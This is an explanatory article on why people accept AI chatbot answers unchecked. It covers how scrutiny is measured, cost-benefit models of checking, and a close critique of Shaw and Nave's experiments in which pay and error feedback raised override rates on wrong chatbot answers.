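# Do incentives, error feedback and prompts to check make users scrutinise AI answers?

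## Why users accept AI answers unchecked, and how scrutiny is measured

Overreliance on AI means adopting an AI system's answer when that answer is wrong. Researchers studied overreliance among users of autopilots and medical decision aids long before they studied it in chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Users can guard against overreliance through scrutiny, which means checking an answer against their own reasoning, knowledge or another source before adopting it. Many users don't check, and researchers have tried to encourage them to do so by giving them incentives to be right, signalling that an answer may be wrong, and asking them to check.

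A family holiday in 2026 is an ordinary example of a user accepting an AI answer unchecked. Maxim, a 33-year-old from Krasnodar in Russia, wanted to fly with his wife and three daughters from Istanbul to North Macedonia. He asked ChatGPT whether Russians needed a visa, and it answered confidently that they did not. According to Mail.ru's *ChatGPT отправил семью туристов из России в ловушку* ("ChatGPT sent a family of tourists from Russia into a trap"), he did not check this against the embassy's website. At check-in an airline employee showed him a rule, in force since March 2022, that requires Russian citizens to have either a Schengen visa or an electronic permit. Maxim showed a screenshot of the chat, but it did not help. The family lost 50,000 roubles (roughly $700) on unused tickets, as well as prepaid bookings, and flew to Bosnia and Herzegovina instead after reading the official entry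 rules. The story rests largely on Maxim's own account, and a Bulgarian report, *ИИ подведе руски туристи* ("AI let Russian tourists down"), presents the chatbot's reply as his claim.

He had money at stake from the start, yet he checked only after the failure at the desk. This one anecdote can't show whether the loss, the error itself or the embarrassment changed his behaviour, but experiments can separate these causes if they measure the right outcome.

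### Cues and outcome measures

A cue is anything outside the content of an AI answer that may lead the user to scrutinise it. A stake is something the user gains by being right or loses by being wrong, such as a payment for each correct answer. An error signal is any sign that a particular answer was or may be wrong. It can come after the user submits an answer, as outcome feedback (being told whether that answer was right or wrong), or before, as when a chatbot marks part of its reply as uncertain. A checking prompt is a message or interface step that asks the user to examine the answer. "Prompt" here does not mean the text that a user types to the AI.

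Once a user has consulted the AI, an experimenter can record whether she follows the answer or overrides it. The override rate is the share of consulted answers that she rejects, and the follow rate is the share she accepts. Neither rate is very informative unless the experimenter separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu define accepting a wrong answer as overreliance and rejecting a right one as underreliance. The two successful outcomes are accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They add that this scheme assumes answers are wholly right or wholly wrong, while language models often produce something in between. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by using questions with a single correct answer, which makes the results easier to interpret but the tasks somewhat less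 realistic.

Published rates also differ in what they count. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports an underreliance rate of 3.9% and an overreliance rate of 1.7%. The underreliance rate is a share of the cases where the AI could have helped, while the overreliance rate is a share of the cases where the humans were initially correct. The 1.7% therefore excludes anyone who started with a wrong answer and then accepted a wrong one from the AI, though the broader definition above would count that as overreliance.

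A higher override rate on wrong answers doesn't by itself show that a cue has worked. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 answers from an AI, 50 right and 50 wrong. Each overrides 5 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and both then receive a cue.

| | Right answers overridden (of 50) | Wrong answers overridden (of 50) | Discrimination | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the cue | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) | 10 points | 55 |
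| Ana, after the cue | 20 (40%) | 25 (50%) | 10 points | 55 |
| Ben, after the cue | 5 (10%) | 25 (50%) | 40 points | 70 |

Discrimination is the override rate on wrong answers minus the override rate on right ones. Ana and Ben both raised their override rate on wrong answers from 20% to 50%, but only Ben has learned to tell wrong answers from right ones. Ana has become more distrustful of both, rejecting 15 more wrong answers and 15 more right ones, so she makes the same number of correct decisions to accept or reject as before.

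The idea comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how observers detect faint signals in noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a task of this kind. The theory separates an observer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell faulty items from sound ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she wants before she calls an item faulty. Ana shifted her criterion and Ben raised his sensitivity. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the two override rates after each is converted into standard-deviation units of a normal curve. By that measure, Ana's sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.25, while Ben's rose to 1.28. Subtracting percentages is cruder but much easier to read, and it also shows that Ben improved. It becomes unreliable mainly when override rates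 are close to 0 or 100%.

In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), participants overrode 20.2% of the wrong AI answers they consulted and 7.3% of the right ones. The difference, about 13 percentage points, is a measure of how well they discriminated between wrong and right answers.

The even split between right and wrong answers also makes Ana's distrust look cheaper than it usually is. Let the AI be right 95 times in 100 and keep everyone's override rates unchanged. Ana now rejects 38 right answers to catch, on average, two and a half wrong ones, and about 60 of her 100 decisions are correct. Ben gets 88. A user who accepts everything without looking gets 95. (All of this counts decisions to accept or reject. Someone who rejects a wrong answer may still put another wrong answer in its place, so the accuracy of final answers needs its own measurement.)

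### Why acceptance is the default

Much of the psychology starts from dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful reasoning (System 2, or deliberation). In Jonathan Evans's 2006 version, people think quickly by default and begin to analyse only when they detect a conflict or feel uncertain. Maxim apparently knew nothing that conflicted with ChatGPT's reply. If he had remembered a friend applying for a Macedonian visa, the reply would have conflicted with that memory and he might have looked further.

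Shaw and Nave, two researchers at the Wharton School, extend this picture with System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI system. They distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator or satellite navigation, but stays in charge of the reasoning and works the result back into her own thinking. In cognitive surrender, she glances at the question, takes the AI's answer and treats it as her own judgment without deliberating. Shaw and Nave expect surrender most when the answer comes fluently, confidently and easily, and when the user is short of time, knows little about the subject or trusts AI a great deal.

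Whether AI deserves its own numbered system is debatable, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that critics find even the two-system scheme simplistic. Either way, deliberation needs a trigger, and an AI answer can arrive before one occurs. A harder problem is telling surrender from offloading, because the difference lies in the user's thinking and experimenters mostly see only the answer she submits. A user who has carefully checked a right answer and one who hasn't read it will both follow it. Wrong answers separate the two better, but a careful user can still miss the mistake, so a low override rate on wrong answers is good evidence of surrender but not proof.

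Users accept AI answers unchecked partly because of how the answers are written. People hesitate when they guess, and listeners take the hesitation as a reason for doubt. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident wording as true statements, so users mistake polish for reliability. Passi and colleagues describe users treating the fluency, length and speed of a reply as signs of its accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". People who mainly used chatbots in that study were also more confident, even when their accuracy was low.

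Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*. They argue that a smooth, single conclusion satisfies users' wish for a definite answer before they start reasoning deliberately (System 2), and that an interface would have to show disagreement to prompt that reasoning. The mechanism is plausible, but they measured no users, and their data come from a machine classification of 1,223 research papers by theme.

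A better test compares visible errors with hidden ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six programming tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code directly. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. On the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not catch. Although the instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which outcomes were available. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they did fix it.

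Participants readily recognised faulty code when the tests failed. Comparing this with their response to silent defects, which the tests missed, is somewhat uneven because nobody could submit a task until the tests passed, so a visible failure forced people to act as well as alerting them. The silent defects are still informative on their own, because participants had a specification, a place to run their own examples and an explicit warning, yet in most cases they accepted the code once it passed the tests.

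Checking also takes effort, and users turn to AI partly to avoid effort. Rita Santos, a traveller who relied on ChatGPT for the visa rules between Vietnam and Cambodia, was stuck at the border for three hours and paid an agency $250 for an urgent visa. She had thought it clever to ask one question instead of spending hours on different websites, according to Rambler's *Туристка воспользовалась советом ChatGPT и застряла на границе двух стран* ("A tourist took ChatGPT's advice and got stuck on the border of two countries"), which cites The Sun. A full check would have taken up the time she had saved. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. How hard an answer is to check also depends on where the user lives. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists patchy internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled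 journals and a shortage of local reference sources among the factors that make checking slow or costly.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe such behaviour as "resource-rational", meaning that people spend their limited time and attention where they seem to matter. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users before the experiment, who similarly said they looked closely at high-priority work and accepted the rest with little scrutiny. One reported checking at first, then stopping once the system was clearly doing a good job.

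That last remark points to trust built on past accuracy, which engineers know from automated machinery. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how operators of systems that very rarely fail turn from active controllers into passive supervisors, and then struggle to understand a failure when it happens. Something similar may happen to AI users within minutes. Participants in the programming experiment caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and across all task orders the catch rate was almost the same before a visible failure (38.9%) as after it (40%). The evidence that scrutiny fades this quickly is therefore weak, though worth following up.

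Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, examines the same concern with a formal model and an experiment on recruiters. In the model, workers have less reason to make an effort as the AI becomes more accurate. The experiment fits the model. As Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker AI stayed more alert and critical. Collins also asks how much harm this inattention does. It may do very little if the AI judges résumés better than the recruiter does.

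### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically superior system may be justified. Passi and colleagues cite an example from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she should take the AI's answer, and that remains good advice even on the one occasion in 100,000 when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld call a standard for judging reliance "outcome-graded" if it depends on how the particular answer turned out, and "strategy-graded" if it depends on what the user could reasonably expect. Overreliance, as defined at the outset, is outcome-graded, so any sensible user of an imperfect system will show some of it, and it makes little sense to aim for zero.

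Effort extends the range of reasonable deference. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a user who sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem herself. A correct result earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving costs effort λ whatever the result. Write P_AI for the AI's chance of being right and P_H for hers. Accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β on average, and solving is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. She does at least as well by accepting whenever

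P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

The fraction at the end is how much less accurate than the user the AI can be before she does better by solving the problem herself. Suppose being right earns her 20 cents more than being wrong (γ + β), and the effort of solving is equivalent to losing 2 cents. The fraction is then 10 percentage points, so a user who would be right 80% of the time on her own does at least as well by accepting the answers of an AI that is right 70% of the time, even if she knows she is more accurate. Holstein and colleagues conclude that incentives alone can lead to overreliance, even when users are rational and well informed.

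This may be worthwhile for the user, but the result is troubling because a patient or an employer can be harmed by the error without saving any effort. The model also doesn't let users verify the AI's answer, as real users often do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) lets its simulated users solve the problem alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and verify its answer. It explicitly counts the effort of verification, including the work of correcting any mistake the user finds.

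### A simple cost-benefit model of checking

The choice between accepting and verifying fits into one line. The following is an illustration of how the cues might work, and nobody should read it as a measured law of behaviour. Checking an answer pays when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance, as the user believes it, that the answer is wrong; d is the chance that a check would find and correct the error; L is the loss from leaving it uncorrected; and c is the cost of checking. The product p × d is the improvement in the user's chance of ending up right. It plays the part that the difference between P_H and P_AI plays in the model of Holstein and colleagues, and L corresponds to their γ + β.

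Suppose checking an answer takes 2 cents' worth of time (c = $0.02) and catches half of all errors (d = 0.5), and each error caught averts a loss of 20 cents (L = $0.20). Checking breaks even when p, the user's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, is 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 20%. A user whose estimate is lower does better by accepting the answer unchecked. If the loss doubles to 40 cents, the break-even value falls to 10%.

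Higher stakes raise L. Error signals raise p, either for one answer ("this figure is uncertain") or for the whole system ("its last answer was wrong"). A checking prompt may lower c, for instance by putting the source next to the claim. It may also work without changing any of the four quantities. The inequality describes a person who is weighing whether to check, but in dual-process theory a user who senses nothing wrong doesn't consider checking at all. A prompt that interrupts her gives her a chance to consider it. Steps designed to make people think before they accept an answer, such as answering the question themselves first or waiting, are called cognitive forcing functions, and experimenters have tested several of them.

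The value of d depends on who is checking. In the programming experiment, beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These rates mix skill with willingness to look, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they can stand in for d. With the other numbers as above, an advanced programmer should check once she puts the chance of an error at 17.5%, and a beginner only at about 60%. Raising the stakes for someone who cannot find the error may do little more than increase effort.

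The same arithmetic gives a different result for Maxim, who stood to lose about $700. Suppose the embassy's website would have given him a certain answer in ten minutes, and that his time was worth $5. Checking was then worthwhile unless he believed the chance of a wrong answer was below about one in 140. Either he believed this, which overestimated the chatbot's reliability, or he never considered the chance of an error. He had enough reason to check in both cases, but an existing stake doesn't prompt users to check if they see no risk to it.

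The gravest omission from the model is the harm that checking can do. A user who examines a right answer may talk herself out of it. Let f be the chance that a check leads her to reject a right answer, and suppose such a mistake costs as much as leaving a wrong one in place. The condition becomes

[p × d − (1 − p) × f] × L > c.

With f at 10% and the other numbers as in the first example, the break-even p rises from 20% to 33%. Even a check that takes no time or effort now does harm unless more than one answer in six is wrong, because below that point the user spoils more right answers than she repairs wrong ones. This is Ana's problem, and it also occurs in practice. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes a fact-checking experiment in which people made too little use of the AI, mostly because they greatly overestimated the accuracy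 of their own information. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* likewise missed good advice more often than they were misled by bad advice, relative to the opportunities for each.

The model has other limitations. It uses the user's belief about p, which may be far from the truth, and a single L for every error, although real losses vary widely. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that a single average score for a human-AI team can hide rare but severe failures. Checking can also show the user how far to trust the system next time and keep her own skills in use. The inequality leaves out both benefits, so someone who applies it answer by answer will check too little over the long run.

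### When errors become rare

As AI systems improve, p falls, and the case for checking any single answer weakens. At the cost and detection rate in the first example, if an AI errs 20% of the time, a check is worthwhile once the potential loss reaches 20 cents. That threshold rises to 80 cents at a 5% error rate and $4 at 1%.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a theoretical result by two Wharton professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, as a "human-AI contracting paradox". Reviewers who almost never find a mistake see little return on their effort, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as the AI improves. An employer may then rationally prefer to accept occasional failures, or even to use a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers attentive. The result assumes that people respond to pay much as the model predicts.

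Other evidence concerns people who are trying to find errors. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed in the laboratory that people searching images miss a target far more often when targets are rare. Vivian Voss, describing that work on a personal blog, gives miss rates of about 7% for common targets and 30% or more for rare ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and that it has been hard to reduce. Adding a second reviewer does not reliably help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people classifying images of blood cells, explains that reviewers who all see few positive cases tend to become biased in the same direction, so combining their judgments may not cancel out their errors.

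In the model's terms, d falls along with p. On Voss's figures, d falls from 93% to 70%, which is small compared with the fall in p. But the fall in d affects people who have already decided to check, and it isn't clear that more pay would fix it.

In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tested whether several cues could restore vigilance in tasks where targets were rare. Participants who were falsely told they had missed cancers went on to miss fewer real ones but raised more false alarms. When the false feedback covered both kinds of mistake, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Signing a pledge reduced the low prevalence effect in a search for letters but not in a search for cancer in mammograms. The feedback results resemble Ana's pattern more than Ben's, and they show how a cue can look effective to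 anyone who counts only the misses.

People searching scans are less attentive when what they are looking for is rare. The same may be true of people checking confident prose for errors, but this is an inference, because the two activities differ. Experiments on AI advice do little to test it, because they usually make errors common so that there are enough to count. About half of the AI answers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment were wrong, and four of the six programming tasks that Dissanayake and colleagues set began with faulty code. Participants therefore meet mistakes far more often than they would with an AI that errs once in a hundred answers. If rarity does reduce attention to text, people would detect a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in these experiments.

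A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer errors in total. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, describes a hypothetical review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people write them. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot ten times as many questions as she used to ask a search engine can get more wrong answers in total, even if the chatbot is wrong less often.

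Checking every answer from an accurate system is thus not worth the effort, but if users check none, serious errors get through along with trivial ones. In Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon and his colleague Alex Moehring suggest ways between the two. Cachon suggests making inspection faster and easier, which lowers c. Moehring suggests automating the decisions on which the AI's confidence is high and sending people the harder ones, which depends on knowing which answers are doubtful. For example, if 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a signal marks 25 answers, including 8 of the wrong ones, p is 32% for a marked answer and about 0.2% for an unmarked one. With the break-even at 20%, the user has good reason to check the 25 marked answers and leave the other 975 alone.

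## The experiment that combined pay with immediate feedback

In the cost-benefit model above, pay raises the loss from an error (L), and error feedback raises the user's estimate of the chance of one (p). Shaw and Nave changed both at once in the last of three experiments in their January 2026 preprint. Participants who got both pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and they did not reject more of the right ones. This resembles Ben's improvement rather than Ana's general distrust. But the design makes it hard to say whether pay or feedback was responsible, or whether participants were scrutinising the AI or just trying harder at the puzzles.

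### The puzzles and the rigged assistant

All three experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes a little work. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Psychologists use such puzzles to separate intuition (System 1) from deliberation (System 2), because anyone who checks the intuitive answer will see that it is wrong.

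The test is much less useful once people know the answers, since remembering "5 cents" takes no deliberation. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) proposes a newer measure of reflection, partly because the classic items have been overused. Nave and a colleague reworded a set of items in 2022 to get round this problem, and Shaw and Nave used seven items adapted from that set.

Participants typed in their own answers. Most also had a chat window beside the puzzle, where they could choose to consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Shaw said in a call that they could ask it about anything, including Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”*, 2026). If they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. On the bat-and-ball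 puzzle, the faulty version would have answered 10 cents. Participants got one version or the other at random on each item, so about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The researchers deliberately made the chatbot optional. Shaw argues in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that showing people a ready-made AI answer is different from letting them decide whether, when and how to ask for one. Optional use makes the experiments more realistic, but it also makes the override rates harder to interpret, because participants chose which answers to consult.

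### Behaviour without the cues

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no AI and 238 had the chat window. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the window solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include the items on which participants never opened the chat, almost half of the total. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

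The chatbot also made participants more confident. Those who used it averaged 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

Participants' accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 14 points when it was wrong. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore made them slightly more accurate on average, at about 51%. If they had used it in the same way whatever its quality, it would have raised their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

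The follow rate of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach unaided, and participants without AI got 54.2% of the items wrong, so many who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all items, but participants opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference when the chat stayed closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when participants opened it (14.3 / 0.528). On that assumption, for every 100 wrong answers they consulted, participants followed about 80 and got about 27 more items wrong than they would have without the chatbot.

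In Study 2, Shaw and Nave tested whether people followed wrong AI answers because they were rushed. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each item and the rest had no time limit. Everyone also solved one item without the chat window, at a random point in the series, as a baseline. The time limit cut accuracy on that item from 46.9% to 32.6%, and on the items with AI from 51.9% to 38.9%. It hardly changed how often people followed the wrong answers they consulted, which was 74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it.

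Participants followed right answers 80.3% of the time without the time limit and 67.4% with it. On these figures, discrimination fell from about 6 points to minus 5, so hurried participants rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and some of it may come from people who ran out of time, since the researchers counted a timeout as a wrong answer.

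### Pay and feedback together

For Study 3, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they were told whether each answer was correct immediately after submitting it. The control group received neither the incentives nor the feedback. As in Study 2, everyone solved one randomly placed item without AI.

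| Study 3 | Control | Pay and feedback | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden, of those consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% | +22.3 |
| Right answers overridden, of those consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% | −4.6 |
| Discrimination | 7.6 points | 34.5 points | +26.9 |
| Accuracy on the item without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% | +21.8 |
| Accuracy when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% | +12.5 |
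| Accuracy when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% | +14.8 |

(The methods section puts 238 people in the group with the cues and 212 in the control group. A later count of the items without AI, one per participant, and the reported standard errors both fit the reverse, so the section probably swaps the two numbers. The percentages would not change.)

The first three rows are good evidence that participants with the cues were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sensitivity measure d′ rises from about 0.3 to 1.2, close to Ben's improvement in the invented example. Out of 100 consulted answers, half of them wrong, the control group would correctly accept or reject 54, and the group with both cues 67. General distrust can't explain this, because it would have made participants reject more right answers, and they rejected fewer.

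Participants given both pay and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted, and their accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. In the control group, accuracy was 37.8 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. With pay and feedback, the gap was 35.5 points. Among people who opened the chat on at least two items, whom Shaw and Nave call AI-Users, the gap was about 50 points in the control group and 44 with pay and feedback. AI-Users were more accurate with pay and feedback than in the control group, both when the chatbot was right (84.8% versus 77.2%) and when it was wrong (40.6% versus 26.8%).

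The cues look even worse in a comparison with unaided performance. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 11.7 points lower than without AI in the control group and 18.7 points lower in the group with pay and feedback. The cues had improved unaided reasoning so much that participants had more accuracy to lose by following bad advice. Each unaided figure rests on a single item per person, so the difference between 11.7 and 18.7 could easily be chance. But the chatbot was clearly less useful on average with pay and feedback. It raised the control group's accuracy from 42.4% to 49.6%, while people with pay and feedback did about equally well with it (63.3%) and without it (64.2%).

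The high error rate also affects how far these results apply elsewhere. If a chatbot were right 95 times in 100, as in the earlier example, the same override rates would give about 84 correct decisions in 100 in the control group and about 90 in the group with both cues, while accepting every answer would give 95. But the override rates would probably change, because feedback would mostly show people that they had been right to follow the chatbot.

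### Which cue did the work

Study 3 had no group with pay alone and none with feedback alone. Shaw and Nave acknowledge in the paper that they tested the two together, and they describe pay as providing the motivation to change course and feedback as providing the means. Accounts of the result tend to leave out the feedback. On the Capitol Forum call, Shaw described the experiment as paying people more for correct answers so that they put in more effort. Shimabukuro (2026), in a critical essay written with the help of the AI system Claude, likewise attributes the rise in override rates to "financial incentives".

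Pay alone probably doesn't account for an improvement of this size. Accuracy on the item without AI rose by 21.8 points, a standardised effect of about 0.44 (Cohen's h). In studies that compared people with and without pay on the Cognitive Reflection Test, Yechiam and Zeif (*Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*) found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (*Cognitive reflection test*, 2019) found no effect of pay across 118 studies. Even when Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023) offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income, scores on the test were only about 0.20 standard deviations higher than with ordinary laboratory pay. These comparisons are rough, because the samples differ and the earlier figures concern scores on the whole test, but they suggest that feedback, or its combination with pay,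 produced a good part of the improvement in Study 3.

Feedback could have helped by teaching participants to distrust their own intuition, which has little to do with AI. A participant who submits 10 cents and learns that this is wrong finds out that the puzzles contain traps, and she may then distrust the first answer that occurs to her on the next one. Since the chatbot's wrong answers were the same tempting answers, she would reject those too. To test whether feedback taught participants to distrust the chatbot or only their own intuition, the chatbot would have to make mistakes that people don't make themselves.

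The two cues may also strengthen each other. In the inequality p × d × L > c, the expected benefit of checking is a product, so raising L does little for someone who thinks the chatbot is almost never wrong. Suppose a participant catches 64% of the wrong answers she checks, which is roughly the unaided accuracy of the group with both cues. Ignoring the lottery, a right answer earns her 20 cents. If she thinks the chatbot errs 10% of the time, checking is worth 0.10 × 0.64 × 20, or about 1.3 cents. If feedback has taught her that it errs half the time, checking is worth 6.4 cents. If she values her time at $9 an hour, the first amount justifies about 5 seconds of checking and the second about 26 seconds. Feedback without pay may also do little, because she loses no money by making an error, though it may hurt her pride. If the model is right, adding up the separate effects of pay and feedback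 would underestimate their joint effect.

Data from Study 3 could help separate the effects of pay and feedback. Nobody had received feedback when they answered the first item, so a difference between the groups on that item would reflect pay and the knowledge that feedback was coming. The main results, however, combine all the items.

### Whether participants deliberated about the AI's answers

Shaw and Nave interpret the result as a "targeted reactivation of System 2". They think participants paused, checked the chatbot's answer and rejected it when it conflicted with other evidence. The word "targeted" is more doubtful than the rest, because participants also did much better on the item without any AI. They seem to have put more effort into the whole task.

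General effort could explain most of the change in override rates. A participant might solve each puzzle herself and reject the chatbot's answer whenever it differs from hers. If trying harder helps her solve more puzzles, she will reject more wrong answers and accept more right ones, even if she takes no special interest in whether the chatbot is reliable. Unaided accuracy and overrides of wrong answers rose by almost the same amount, 21.8 and 22.3 points respectively.

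The match may be partly a coincidence, because people probably consulted the chatbot on the items they found harder. In the control group, the rate of overriding wrong chatbot answers was about 47% of the rate of solving items unaided. With pay and feedback it was 66%, so participants may also have become more willing to back their own answer against the chatbot's. That would be a change in how they treated AI advice, but a smaller one than the doubling of the override rate suggests.

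Shaw and Nave also tested whether pay and feedback raised accuracy more when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and found no significant difference (p = 0.609). This is consistent with the improvement in discrimination, because people who discriminate better keep more right answers and reject more wrong ones, so their accuracy rises on both kinds of item. But the researchers found no sign in this test that participants' accuracy came to depend less on whether the chatbot was right. When they pooled all three studies, the odds of a correct answer were 15.5 times as high with a right chatbot as with a wrong one under ordinary conditions, and 11.1 times as high with pay and feedback. The margin of error around the second figure, 6.5 to 18.8, includes the first.

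The override rates are also hard to interpret because they cover only items on which participants opened the chat, and the main text doesn't give each group's rate of chat use in Study 3. The cues could have changed who consulted the chatbot. Suppose control participants get 50 wrong answers from the chatbot and override 10 of them. If pay leads participants to work alone on 26 of the 40 items where they would have followed the wrong answer, the override rate rises from 20% to 42% (10 of 24), although nobody treats an AI answer any differently.

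The follow rate on right answers counts against this simple version. If the same 26 uncritical followers had also stopped consulting right answers, that rate would have fallen from 88% to about 75%, but it rose to 92.2%. Participants with the cues may instead have solved the puzzle first more often and then opened the chat to compare, which could explain both changes. This would be real scrutiny as defined here, but it would come from a change in when people consult the AI. Data on when each participant opened the chat would help to show whether this happened.

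Shaw and Nave did not observe how participants deliberated in Study 3. The main text reports answers and confidence but no response times, and participants did not explain their reasoning. Shaw and Nave instead classify the cases in which a participant consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They count a case as cognitive surrender if the participant followed that answer and as cognitive offloading if the participant overrode it and answered correctly. In the pooled data, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, the participant rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. With pay and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

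Someone who thinks hard about the bat and the ball, settles on 10 cents and then sees the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. So would someone who can't solve the puzzle and sensibly goes with the chatbot's answer. A participant who would otherwise have submitted the tempting answer loses nothing by following this chatbot, because it gives her either the right answer or the same wrong one. Even if feedback had taught her that the chatbot was wrong half the time, she would have had no reason to stop following it.

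This weakens one inference the researchers hoped to draw from Study 3. They reasoned that if people defer to AI because they think it is accurate, direct signals of error should make them defer less, and any deference that remained would look more like surrender. But the feedback was about participants' own answers, so it exposed a chatbot's mistake only when they could connect the two. Participants also had little time to learn, since there were only seven items.

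The confidence ratings show little sign that pay and feedback made participants doubt the chatbot more. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence in each answer before receiving feedback on it. Their confidence averaged 82.2 on items with AI and 77.5 on the item without it, and they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Pay and feedback did not reliably change these ratings, whereas a general suspicion of AI answers would probably have lowered them on the items with the chatbot. Confidence was still related to accuracy, as a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

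Results for people who rarely used the chatbot also suggest a broad increase in effort. Among those who opened it once or never, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.6% with pay and feedback. Among frequent users, it rose from about 52% to 63% when averaged over right and wrong chatbots. Shaw and Nave found no significant evidence that pay and feedback changed the characteristic pattern of either group. However, they sorted people by how often they used the chat during the experiment, which pay and feedback may have influenced. The frequent users in the two conditions may therefore have been different kinds of people, so the fall in their gap from 50 to 44 points is less reliable than the comparisons between whole conditions.

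### Who resisted wrong answers

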